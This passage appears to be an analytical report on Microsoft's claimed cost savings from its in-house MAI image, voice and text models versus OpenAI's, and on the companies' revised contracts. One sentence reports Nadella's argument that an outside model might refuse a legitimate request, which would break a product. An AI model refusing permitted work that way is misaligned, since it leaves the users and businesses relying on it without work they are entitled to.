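GPT-Image-2 therefore costs Microsoft up to about six times as much to run as its own model for the same work. Small changes in a percentage this high noticeably change the ratio. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Microsoft is replacing OpenAI image models in PowerPoint, Bing*, Suleyman said the MAI models were about 85 percent cheaper to run in PowerPoint, which would be a cost ratio of about 6.7 to 1.

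Suleyman's version also dropped two important qualifications. Microsoft AI wrote "up to 84%", so 84 percent is the largest saving, and the average could be much lower. Microsoft has not published an average for PowerPoint. For its in-house models as a group, Suleyman gives savings of 50 to 90 percent "in many cases".

The figure also covers only image-to-image work, in which a user changes an existing picture, for example by replacing the background of a product photograph or recolouring an illustration to match the slides. Microsoft has published no saving for making new pictures from written descriptions. GPT-Image-2 has a larger lead in quality there, so Microsoft would have less reason to replace it.

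PowerPoint users don't receive the saving directly, because they pay a subscription for Copilot rather than a fee per image. But GPU cost is the right measure for Microsoft. Bloomberg reports that the company currently gets OpenAI's models free but has to provide the computing to run them, so GPUs probably account for most of what each additional image costs Microsoft.

The biggest gap in the claim is that Microsoft AI does not say which quality setting it used for GPT-Image-2, which uses about four times as many output tokens per picture at high quality as at medium. The table below compares list prices for a new picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, calculated from Artificial Analysis' September figures.

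| Variant | Compared with GPT-Image-2 (high) | Compared with GPT-Image-2 (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | 91% cheaper (10.6 to 1) | 62% cheaper (2.7 to 1) |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 77% cheaper (4.4 to 1) | 9% cheaper (1.1 to 1) |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 49% cheaper (1.9 to 1) | About twice the price |

Compared with GPT-Image-2 at its high setting, the base model saves less than 84 percent and Flash saves more. At the medium setting, even Flash saves well under 84 percent. The claim is therefore most plausible if Microsoft compared Flash with GPT-Image-2 at high quality.

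List prices can't confirm the gap in GPU cost, because each company sets its own profit margin. If OpenAI charged several times what an image costs to make, while Microsoft sold close to cost to attract customers, the gap in GPU cost would be much smaller than the gap in price. It would be larger if Microsoft took the bigger margin.

The difference in price between two of Microsoft's image models greatly understates the difference in what they cost to run, even though one company made both. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) introduced a model that makes four times as many pictures per GPU as MAI-Image-2, which cuts GPU time per picture by 75 percent. Microsoft set the new model's price only 41 percent lower.

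That April post is also a good example of how to report an efficiency claim. Microsoft AI gave the test date, the chip (Nvidia's H100) and the image size, and said it had held both models to the same target for waiting time. It also warned that results vary with the number of requests the GPU handles at once. The July claim for PowerPoint has none of these details.

In September Microsoft AI did specify a quality setting when it said that a newer model, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-Image-2 at medium quality, with "72% greater efficiency". Read literally, this means 1.72 times as many pictures from the same GPU, or a saving of 42 percent. If Microsoft AI meant that each picture costs 72 percent less, the ratio is 3.6 to 1. Both ratios are well below the 6.25 to 1 implied by July's 84 percent. MAI-Image-2.6-Flash is a different model and can make larger pictures, so this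 doesn't disprove the July figure, but it suggests that the figure depends on a more expensive setting or on unusually favourable cases.

Microsoft's actual saving depends on which setting PowerPoint used for GPT-Image-2. If PowerPoint ran it at medium, a comparison with high would overstate the saving. There is weak evidence that PowerPoint does not use the best setting. Office Watch gave the same prompt to ChatGPT, which used an older OpenAI model, and found the result significantly better than the one from GPT-Image-2 in PowerPoint. But this was a single prompt, and Copilot may have changed the wording before passing it on.

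### The 89 percent saving in the call centre

The 89 percent saving Microsoft claims for MAI-Voice-2-Flash in Dynamics 365 Contact Center is larger and harder to interpret. It is again an "up to" figure. At that maximum, a GPU that used to generate speech for 100 calls at once could handle about 900.

Neither Microsoft AI nor Suleyman says what the model was compared with. The headline of *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models* gives the figure as "up to 89% versus OpenAI", but the article gives no baseline for the voice figure. The headline seems to combine the call-centre percentage with the OpenAI comparison for PowerPoint.

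OpenAI's speech models are one possible baseline. The contact centre could also have used an older Microsoft voice, since Microsoft has sold synthetic voices through Azure for years. The standard MAI-Voice-2 is less likely. Microsoft says Flash is twice as fast as that model, which would normally halve the GPU time, a saving of 50 percent. To reach 89 percent, Flash would also have to run on much cheaper chips or handle many more calls at once.

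Microsoft does not name the baseline for the 89 percent figure, so there are no list prices to compare. The only price gap Microsoft gives for Flash is the 32 percent discount from MAI-Voice-2, which may be unrelated to the 89 percent figure.

It is also unclear how much of a call the figure covers, since speech recognition and the language model use computing power too. If the voice accounted for a fifth of a call's GPU cost, cutting that part by 89 percent would reduce the call's total GPU cost by about 18 percent. That saving would still be useful to a company that handles millions of calls, but it would not reduce the cost of running a call centre to a ninth.

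Microsoft could clear up most of this by naming the previous voice model and saying whether the figure includes anything besides speech generation.

### Save rates, waiting times and efficiency in OneDrive

The OneDrive results are more informative in one respect, because they include something that users did. Microsoft AI says that save rates have risen by 26 percent since it made MAI-Image-2.5 the default for "key" editing tasks. A save rate is presumably the share of edited pictures that people keep. This is a sensible measure, because someone who saves an edited picture is probably satisfied with it.

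Microsoft AI doesn't give the save rates before and after, so the 26 percent could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If people used to save 40 percent of edits, for example, a relative increase would bring the rate to about 50 percent, while an increase in percentage points would bring it to 66 percent. The relative reading is more likely, since companies usually report product results that way.

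The words "since rollout" suggest that Microsoft compared the periods before and after the change. Other things may have changed too, for example if Microsoft moved the save button, suggested better edits, or opened the feature to people with different habits. Users also tend to play with a feature when it is new. Even if the new model had a real effect, it could have come from faster results rather than better pictures, because people who get a result sooner are less likely to give up.

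A controlled test would deal with most of these problems. Microsoft would randomly assign OneDrive users to the old or the new model during the same weeks, with the same buttons and suggested edits, and without telling them which model they had. It would decide in advance what counts as a save and how long to run the test. It would also count failed edits, since leaving them out would inflate the save rate of a model that often returns errors. With 10,000 edits per model and save rates near 40 and 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points if the edits were independent. Microsoft could probably collect that many edits from OneDrive quickly. Large software companies run such tests routinely, and Microsoft may well have done so here, but it has not described one.

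The second OneDrive result is a cut of about 25 percent in P95 latency, the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. For example, a P95 latency of 20 seconds would fall to 15. This matters to users because the slowest requests make software feel broken. A typical edit, though, could be much faster than before or no faster at all. P95 latency also depends heavily on how busy the servers are. If Microsoft gave the new model more spare GPUs than the old one had, requests would spend less time in the queue even if both models took equally long to make a picture.

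Microsoft AI also reports 2.5 times greater efficiency "under medium-utilization production workloads". If this means edits per unit of GPU cost, each edit costs 60 percent less. Utilisation matters because a GPU costs much the same whether it is busy or idle, so each edit costs more when the GPU makes fewer of them. For example, if a GPU costs $2 an hour and can make 1,000 edits in that time, each edit costs 0.2 cents at full load and 0.4 cents at half load. A fair comparison has to put both models under the same load, and Microsoft AI at least indicates roughly what that load was.

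Six days later, Suleyman described the result as "up to 2.5x greater token efficiency". His wording makes the figure a maximum and refers to a different quantity, so his post and the July announcement can't both describe the same measurement precisely. Token efficiency normally means doing the same job with fewer tokens. A model that needs 1,000 tokens for an edit is 2.5 times as token-efficient as one that needs 2,500, but if each of its tokens takes twice as much computing, the saving in GPU cost is only 20 percent.

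Microsoft doesn't name the model that OneDrive used before, so the OneDrive figures may not be comparisons with OpenAI. A different baseline could also explain why the efficiency gain is so much smaller than in PowerPoint. Another likely reason is that the PowerPoint figure is a best case, while Microsoft describes the OneDrive figure as applying to ordinary conditions. OneDrive's 60 percent is therefore probably a better rough guide to what Microsoft typically saves than PowerPoint's 84 percent.

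### How a model becomes cheaper to run

The GPU cost of a picture is the hourly cost of the chip divided by the number of pictures it makes in an hour. If a chip costs $2 an hour and makes 600 pictures in that time, each picture costs a third of a cent. To cut that cost by 84 percent, Microsoft would need to make 3,750 pictures an hour on the same chip, use a cheaper chip, or do some of both.

A smaller model needs fewer calculations for each step and may fit on one chip where a larger model needs several. Microsoft gives no size for Flash or GPT-Image-2, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving comes from a difference in size.

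**Fewer steps** reduce the computing almost in proportion, but Microsoft does not disclose the number of steps for any of the three variants.

**Fewer tokens** per picture also reduce the computing needed. Suleyman confirms this in general terms, saying that Microsoft's in-house models maintain or improve quality "while using significantly fewer tokens". The gap in billed tokens between the image models (about 1,000 per picture, against 7,000 for GPT-Image-2 at high quality) would by itself produce a saving of 85 percent if every token took the same amount of computing. That is very close to Microsoft's figure, but the match may well be a coincidence, because the two companies define their tokens separately and there is no reason to expect that a token takes the same amount of computing in both models.

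**Batching** means processing several requests together, so that the chip does more work each time it loads the model's parameters from memory. It raises the number of pictures per hour but can make individual users wait longer. Microsoft AI used optimised batches in its April test of MAI-Image-2-Efficient, but it has not said how it batches requests in PowerPoint.

Older chips are cheaper, and there is less competition for them. Suleyman says that Microsoft's model for Excel is small enough to run on Nvidia's A100 or H100, which date from 2020 and 2022, and that its cybersecurity model also runs on H100s. Another benefit, according to *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models*, is that the newest chips are then available for training. Microsoft has not said which chips run the image and voice models in its products. The April test shows only that Microsoft can run a closely related image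 model on an H100.

Suleyman says Microsoft's own chip, Maia 200, gives 40 percent better performance per watt with MAI models. He does not name the models or the chip he compared it with. A 40 percent gain would cut the electricity needed for the same work by about 29 percent. Electricity is only part of the cost of running a model, so this could explain only a small part of an 84 percent saving.

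The savings from these methods multiply. As a hypothetical example, if Microsoft halved the calculations per step, halved the number of steps and ran the model on hardware that was 36 percent cheaper for the same work, the cost would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.16 of the original. That is an 84 percent saving, the same as in PowerPoint, so the claim does not require a technical breakthrough. There is usually plenty of room to cut the cost of a large general-purpose model when the job is as narrow as editing pictures for slides.

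A company can also save money by sending only easy requests to the cheaper model. PowerPoint has an "Auto" setting that picks an image model for each request. If it sends simple backgrounds to Microsoft's model and complicated diagrams to GPT-Image-2, the two models' average costs and satisfaction scores will come from different kinds of requests. Microsoft doesn't say whether it ran both models on the same requests, which it would have to do to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the selection.

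### What users have found

In the interview with Bloomberg, Suleyman said of Microsoft's image technology, "It's faster, it's cheaper, it's higher quality, it drives better retention". Microsoft has published no figure for its image models on retention, the share of people who come back to a product. In blind votes, all three MAI-Image-2.5 variants scored below GPT-Image-2.

The most detailed outside account of MAI-Image-2.5-Flash in PowerPoint is unfavourable. Office Watch asked each model in the menu for a picture of a street protest with three signs, each carrying a different slogan. GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-1.5 and Flux all produced it, though Flux took many attempts. MAI-Image-2.5-Flash kept returning errors, and Copilot eventually offered to build the scene out of PowerPoint's own shapes and text boxes.

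Office Watch suspected a shortage of server capacity, which it found surprising for a model that Microsoft promotes as efficient. The problem may have been temporary, and one reviewer's experience is weak evidence about the service as a whole. But such errors also affect how to interpret Microsoft's figures, because a failed request can use GPU time without producing a picture, and the user then tries again. If one request in four failed after using as much GPU time as a successful one, each successful picture would cost a third more than the cost per request.

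Office Watch also recommends Flash for plain backgrounds and short headings, but warns that Flash drops details in complex diagrams and sometimes gives people an extra finger. The article shows no pictures from the model, so the basis for this assessment is unclear. It recommends GPT-Image-2 for slides with a lot of text and GPT-Image-1.5 for quick edits. The last recommendation is awkward for Microsoft, which reports the 84 percent saving for editing.

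The author also worries that Auto will favour Microsoft's cheaper models over the best one for the task. There is no evidence that it does, but Microsoft has an obvious financial reason to do so, and people who leave the menu on Auto may not notice which model they got.

In late 2024 Microsoft moved Bing Image Creator to a newer version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and regular users complained that the pictures looked "plasticky". The new version was also worse at imitating artistic styles, according to Windows Latest's *Bing Image Creator DALL-E 3 PR16* (2025). Microsoft went back to the earlier version in January 2025. It had presented the change as an upgrade, so its own tests had evidently failed to predict users' reactions.

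There is no sign of a similar revolt or reversal after Microsoft made MAI-Image-2.5 the default. This is weak evidence that users are satisfied, because people who dislike a free image generator can use another one. Microsoft has published no save rate, waiting time or cost for Bing Image Creator, the only one of the three image products that it describes as fully in-house by default. The reactions on X that *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models* collected are mostly about Microsoft's strategy of using small models or its reputation for ignoring feedback, and none describes a picture or a voice.

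There is even less evidence from customers for the voice model. Microsoft AI says that T-Mobile and EasyJet use Dynamics 365 Contact Center and that MAI-Voice-2-Flash now powers it. Bloomberg reported that the two companies were using Microsoft's newest voice models in their call centres. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Microsoft AI's wording, because a company can use the platform with a different voice or only to pass calls to human staff. Neither Microsoft AI nor Bloomberg quotes anyone from T-Mobile or EasyJet, and neither says how many of the two companies' callers have heard the new voice.

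## Does the release reduce Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI?

The July release made Microsoft less reliant on OpenAI for images, because cheaper models in the MAI-Image-2.5 family replaced OpenAI's in Bing Image Creator and PowerPoint. MAI-Image-2.5-Pro contributed little to this change. MAI-Voice-2-Flash now generates speech in Microsoft's call-centre software, but the model it replaced may not have come from OpenAI. The change is much smaller for text, where Microsoft's own models handled a small share of Copilot's work in July. Microsoft also has a long-term licence to OpenAI's technology, owns a large stake in the company and earns a large income from it.

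### The contracts between the two companies

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Hajdari reported in *Microsoft launches its own AI models to take on OpenAI and Anthropic* that Microsoft had committed $13 billion by the Build conference in June 2026.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) said that day that Microsoft supported its plan to form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

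Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called this "the most important aspect" of the 2025 deal and noted that Microsoft was using OpenAI or Anthropic models in Copilot while it developed its own (China Daily, 2025).

On 27 April 2026, three months before the release of MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, the companies changed the terms again.

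| | After October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 percent of revenue, until OpenAI achieves AGI | 20 percent of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Restricted in favour of Azure | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |

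Microsoft published the April terms in the same words as OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, noted that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on whether it achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Microsoft can use OpenAI's models just as before, but its rights are now non-exclusive. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*, OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies. Microsoft gave up an advantage over its competitors but kept its supply of models, so it could have gone on using GPT-Image-2 and its successors in PowerPoint until 2032 without building an image model. Until then, the case for MAI models has to rest on cost, quality and bargaining power. After 2032, Microsoft will need either a new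 contract or models good enough to replace OpenAI's.

Some of Microsoft's savings may also come from adapting OpenAI's technology under the licence, rather than from replacing it. According to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella told investors in April that Microsoft was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their costs.

### Why replacing a free model saves money

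Bloomberg reports that Microsoft pays nothing for access to OpenAI's models but must supply the computing. Suppose a picture made with GPT-Image-2 uses 2 cents of GPU time. If Microsoft's own model needs 84 percent less (its best case in PowerPoint), the picture costs about a third of a cent and Microsoft saves 1.7 cents. If Microsoft also paid OpenAI 3 cents for each GPT-Image-2 picture, using its own model would save 4.7 cents.

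Microsoft does pay such fees to Anthropic. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) reports that Suleyman told Bloomberg the fees add up to a lot of money and that Microsoft aims to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". Microsoft may therefore save more per request by replacing an Anthropic model than by replacing a similar OpenAI model, although most of the July coverage was about OpenAI. Hajdari wrote that Microsoft could avoid the fees it pays to outside providers, a description that fits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

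If Microsoft wasn't paying OpenAI for the pictures in PowerPoint, OpenAI also loses no licence income when PowerPoint stops using its model.

Microsoft's saving may be worth more than the cost of the GPU time, because it can rent the freed GPUs to Azure customers. On the earnings call of 29 July, transcribed by Microsoft (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood said demand for Azure still exceeded capacity and that efficiency gains were "quickly monetized". If a GPU hour costs Microsoft $2 and Azure can rent it out for $4, each hour that PowerPoint no longer needs brings in $4. Hood also called model diversification "a margin improvement opportunity", but she gave no amount and mentioned it alongside Microsoft's own chips and other ways to run its data centres more efficiently.

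Far more money flows the other way, from OpenAI to Microsoft. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter from July to September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). If all of that counted as revenue, it would be about 11 percent of Microsoft's total for the quarter. The article is labelled as AI-assisted, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Microsoft's official numbers are less specific. In July Hood said that nearly 90 percent of the past year's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from customers other than "frontier model companies", meaning developers of the most advanced models. A little over $21 billion therefore came from OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies.

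An in-house image model does not reduce Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI as a customer, and OpenAI makes up a larger share of Microsoft's future orders than it did a year ago. In July, Microsoft had $678 billion in signed commercial contracts that it had not yet fulfilled. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, which implies an earlier total of about $368 billion. Without OpenAI, the increase was 25 percent. Even if none of the earlier total came from OpenAI, 25 percent growth would bring other customers' contracts to only $461 billion, so OpenAI must account for at least $217 billion, or nearly a third of the current total.

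Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also affects its profits, although the effect was small in the latest quarter. In July to September, Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, investments in OpenAI added $207 million to a net income of $36.6 billion. A year earlier, they reduced net income by $3.1 billion.

### How much work has moved in-house

Microsoft has reduced its reliance on OpenAI most in image generation, and it started well before July. In April, Nadella said that the older MAI-Image-2 was already generating images in Bing and PowerPoint (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*). By July, Bing Image Creator used only Microsoft's own models by default, but PowerPoint still let users choose OpenAI's GPT Image or Flux. Microsoft has not published the share of PowerPoint images that each model generates.

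Suleyman told Bloomberg in July that Microsoft was using MAI models in more than half of its products and testing them in all of them. A product counts toward that figure whether an MAI model handles every request or one minor feature, so OpenAI's models could still handle most of the workload.

Early figures for text suggest that MAI models handled only a small share of Copilot prompts. Channel Insider, citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 July that the models were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook, while Copilot processed millions. If those figures mean just under 100,000 and at least 2 million, the MAI share was at most 5 percent. It was probably far lower, because Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats by the end of July. If each seat produced one prompt a week, 100,000 prompts would be about a third of one percent of the total.

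Newer figures come from the earnings call of 28 October. A Chinese version of the call, 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026), includes Nadella's update on Microsoft's own models:

- MAI Code Flash, a coding model, had 3 million users in GitHub Copilot in the previous month. GitHub Copilot had 50 million users in July, so this was about 6 percent of them. The share of active users could be higher, because Microsoft may count people in the 50 million who rarely use the product.
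- MAI Cyber, a security model, ran more than 40 percent of the scans in Microsoft's code scanner, with an 18 percent lower cost per scan.

The 18 percent saving reported for the scanner is ambiguous. If it applies only to the scans that use MAI Cyber, which make up 40 percent of the total, Microsoft's scanning bill falls by about 7 percent. If it is the average over all scans, the ones that moved to MAI Cyber must have become about 45 percent cheaper. Either way, the product now uses MAI Cyber for 40 percent of its scans, a much larger share than Microsoft's own models had in Excel and Outlook in July.

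Nadella gave no traffic share for the image or voice models in that update, but he said that Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, had benefited directly from big improvements in those models. Microsoft's cloud business was therefore gaining from OpenAI's progress while its product teams were replacing some of OpenAI's models.

*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports, from the same call, that 90 percent of Copilot queries used "auto mode", in which the software chooses a model for each task. Microsoft therefore now decides which model answers most queries, and it could move much of that work to its own models without any action from users. The 90 percent figure doesn't show whether it has, because the figure would be the same if auto mode sent every query to OpenAI.

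At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft published prices and test results but no traffic figures. Microsoft AI said that its new MAI Code 2 reached 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. It also said that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. These results suggest that Microsoft could move more work in-house, including some difficult work, but they don't show how much it has moved.

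### The test in Excel and GitHub Copilot

On the day it released MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, Microsoft AI also published results for text models in two of its products. These results are the best available test of whether the savings in images and speech carry over to text. Text is harder for a small model to handle because the requests vary much more.

Both models come from MAI-Code-1-Flash, which Microsoft AI trained inside GitHub Copilot's "harness", the software that gives a model instructions, files and tools, and carries out the actions it chooses. Microsoft AI then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model further in a practice version of Excel. The model receives a spreadsheet task and takes an action, such as writing a formula. The software executes the action, the model reviews the result, and a grader scores the finished work. Training then adjusts the model's parameters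 to make high-scoring actions more likely. This lets Microsoft teach a coding model spreadsheet work without training a new model from scratch.

In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft AI compared the model with GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, small models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Measure | Compared with GPT-5.4 Mini | Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code that developers accepted | About 10% higher rate | About 10% higher rate |
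| Developers returning on several days | 6% more likely | 11% more likely |
| Median token use | 10% lower | 10% lower |

These figures measure what developers did, which is an advantage over benchmark scores. But Microsoft AI doesn't say whether it assigned the models at random. If developers picked the model themselves, those who chose MAI-Code-1-Flash may have had easier tasks, and people accept more code when the task is easy. Microsoft AI also reports that developers took more turns with its model. They could have been interested, or they could have been asking the model to correct its mistakes. The extra turns could also cancel the saving in tokens. If the model uses 10 percent fewer tokens per turn but needs 12 percent more turns, it uses slightly more tokens in total.

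The comparison also covers only small models. Outperforming GPT-5.4 Mini is a good reason to stop using it, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft can do without OpenAI's strongest models.

The Excel result is more ambitious because the comparison is with GPT-5.6, a much more capable model. Microsoft AI says that user feedback puts its own model "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" at a lower cost. It doesn't list those tasks, give their share of all requests or publish the feedback scores. They presumably include adding up sales by region but not building a ten-year loan model with linked scenarios, which a finance department may care about much more. User feedback can also miss spreadsheet errors, because people can easily see whether a table is tidy but may not notice that a formula leaves out the last row.

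The pattern therefore seems to extend to only some text tasks. For Excel, as for image editing in PowerPoint, Microsoft trained a cheaper model to do a narrow, frequent task about as well as a large general model. The evidence of quality is weaker for Excel than for images, because the image models have been through outside blind votes, while the only evidence for Excel is Microsoft's own summary of its users' feedback.

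### Growing independence

Suleyman is the main advocate of the view that Microsoft is becoming independent of OpenAI. He reportedly told a staff meeting in October that the company had been "set free" to pursue its own frontier ambitions (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). The Next Web's *Microsoft is rewiring itself for the AI era, on offence and defence* interpreted July's change in the same way, arguing that each app Microsoft moves in-house makes OpenAI look less like a partner and more like a vendor.

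The image models are good evidence for this view. Microsoft replaced OpenAI's model as the default in a popular product, and within four months it had an image editor that ranked slightly above OpenAI's best in outside votes. If OpenAI withdrew its image models, Microsoft could keep its image features running without much loss of quality.

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI is harder to reduce for text, where the strongest evidence of progress is a model that was still unfinished in October. Microsoft AI announced on 15 October that it had completed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for MAI-Base-2, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Pre-training took 38 days on about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or nearly 15 million chip-hours. Suleyman reportedly told staff that the model beat the one behind GPT-5.6 while using about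 a quarter of the computing.

Ehsan points out that this comparison rests on private tests of how well the model predicts patterns and that Microsoft published no benchmarks with it. An advantage in the raw model can also disappear during post-training, which turns it into something people can use. OpenAI had already moved on to its GPT-6 models by October, so Microsoft would not have caught up even if its model had clearly beaten GPT-5.6.

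Microsoft's own target suggests that it expects to trail the leading models. The company wants its models to come close to the leading ones three to six months after those appear, and to cost far less to train, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. That is a sensible way to save money, but even if Microsoft succeeds, another company will have the best model for those three to six months, and customers who want it will expect to find it in Copilot and Foundry. Suleyman's plan to eliminate outside fees would then work for most tasks but not for the newest and most difficult ones.

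### The cheapest adequate model for each task

Nadella, by contrast, said on the July call that Microsoft was building a system in which "every model is substitutable", according to Microsoft's transcript. The harness, the user's data and the record of earlier work stay outside the model, so Microsoft can swap one model for another without rebuilding the product. He told analysts that companies should use frontier models where they need them and cheaper models elsewhere.

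Cost is only one of his reasons. He also argues that a model might refuse a legitimate request or disappear, and a product that depends on it would stop working. Suleyman made the same argument that day, writing that a company could lose access to a model through a security incident, a policy disagreement or a geopolitical shift. So the two men agree on more than their public statements about OpenAI and Anthropic suggest.

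The clearest example is MDASH, Microsoft's security system, which uses several AI agents to search code for vulnerabilities. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) presented a new in-house model for the system on 27 July. The model can handle up to 90 percent of the tasks, and MDASH sends the hardest 10 percent to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Suleyman reports that the combination came first on CyberGym, a security benchmark, 12 percentage points ahead of Mythos, a much larger rival model, and at half the cost. OpenAI's model contributed to that score, so it doesn't show how well Microsoft's model performs alone.

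Even if Microsoft's own small model handles most tasks, running OpenAI's large model could still account for most of the cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a task costs $1 with the large model and 20 cents with the small one. A hundred tasks would cost $100 with the large model alone. If the small model handles 90 of them, the total falls to $28, and the large model accounts for $10 of it, or 36 percent. But hard tasks tend to take longer. If the ten tasks left to the large model are hard ones that cost $5 each, the total falls from $140 to $68, and the large model's share is 74 percent.

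Other evidence fits Nadella's description. PowerPoint's menu offers models from three companies. Foundry offered more than 11,000 models in July, and Microsoft reported that the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of the year. In October, Copilot Fusion, which combines several models for software development, became generally available. According to AlphaSense, it is meant to deliver frontier-level quality at up to 77 percent lower cost. Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip runs OpenAI's models as well as MAI's.

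The weak point is the word "every". Swapping models is easy in software, but the product still has to work well afterwards. For image editing it does, because the leading models are close in quality. In MDASH, Microsoft still chose an OpenAI model for the hardest tasks, presumably because its own wasn't good enough. It could perhaps use an Anthropic model there instead. That would make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI but not on outside suppliers, and it wouldn't require any MAI models. Microsoft has invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Hajdari, which suggests it takes this route seriously too.

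### Easy tasks and hard ones

Sceptics accept most of these facts but think they show that little has changed. The Next Web qualified its own talk of independence, noting that Microsoft claims to match OpenAI only on "common" tasks and that much of the rollout was still in testing. Channel Insider wrote in July that Microsoft continued to rely heavily on outside models. On this view, Microsoft has moved the easy work in-house because a small model can compete there, but it still needs OpenAI for the work that makes customers pay for Copilot.

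Microsoft's wording supports them, because it limits each claim roughly to work where OpenAI has little or no advantage. The Excel result covers "the most common tasks", and the MDASH design reserves the hardest tenth for GPT-5.4. The 84 percent saving in PowerPoint is for editing pictures, where GPT-Image-2 had a narrow lead, not for making new ones, where its lead was larger.

But Microsoft's own models have been taking on harder tasks. The company released its first image model in late 2025 and had the top-ranked image editor a year later. In security, it still needed GPT-5.4 for the hardest problems in July, but in November it claimed that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat the much newer GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark. If that result holds up on real code, the sceptics' best example will be out of date. However, Microsoft chose the benchmark, and it has not said that MDASH can now work without OpenAI.

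Easy tasks can also be valuable. Most people who ask PowerPoint to change a background will never need anything harder, and they make up a large part of the demand for GPUs. Microsoft's costs depend on how much computing the easy tasks use in total, but the hard tasks matter more to its bargaining position with OpenAI because it can't yet do them itself or take them elsewhere.

Nadella's account and the sceptics' are largely compatible, since in both a cheap model handles most tasks and an outside model handles the rest. They disagree about whether needing the outside model is a weakness. If several companies can supply it, Microsoft can choose between them, and its remaining reliance on OpenAI is mild. If only OpenAI has a model good enough for some important job, Microsoft needs OpenAI for as long as that remains true. To settle the question, Microsoft would have to publish each supplier's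 share of Copilot's computing and how well Copilot performs without OpenAI's models.

### OpenAI's own moves away from Microsoft

OpenAI had also begun reducing its reliance on Microsoft before July. It planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. The April amendment then allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud.

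Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, called the amendment "a big milestone" and said OpenAI's products would now be available "across all clouds", according to w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access*. She also said Microsoft would remain OpenAI's primary cloud partner.

OpenAI's ability to sell through other clouds affects Microsoft more than the loss of PowerPoint's image requests affects OpenAI. Companies that wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud provider used to have a strong reason to choose Azure, but now they can get them from Amazon or others. Models that only Microsoft makes, such as MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash, could give customers another reason to use Foundry, but only if they are good or cheap enough. Pro was neither much better than the base MAI-Image-2.5 nor cheap. Microsoft still receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue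 through 2030, up to a cap, so it should earn something even when OpenAI sells through a competitor.

OpenAI seems to have made no public response to Microsoft's replacement of its image models. Bloomberg's report on the change quotes only Suleyman.
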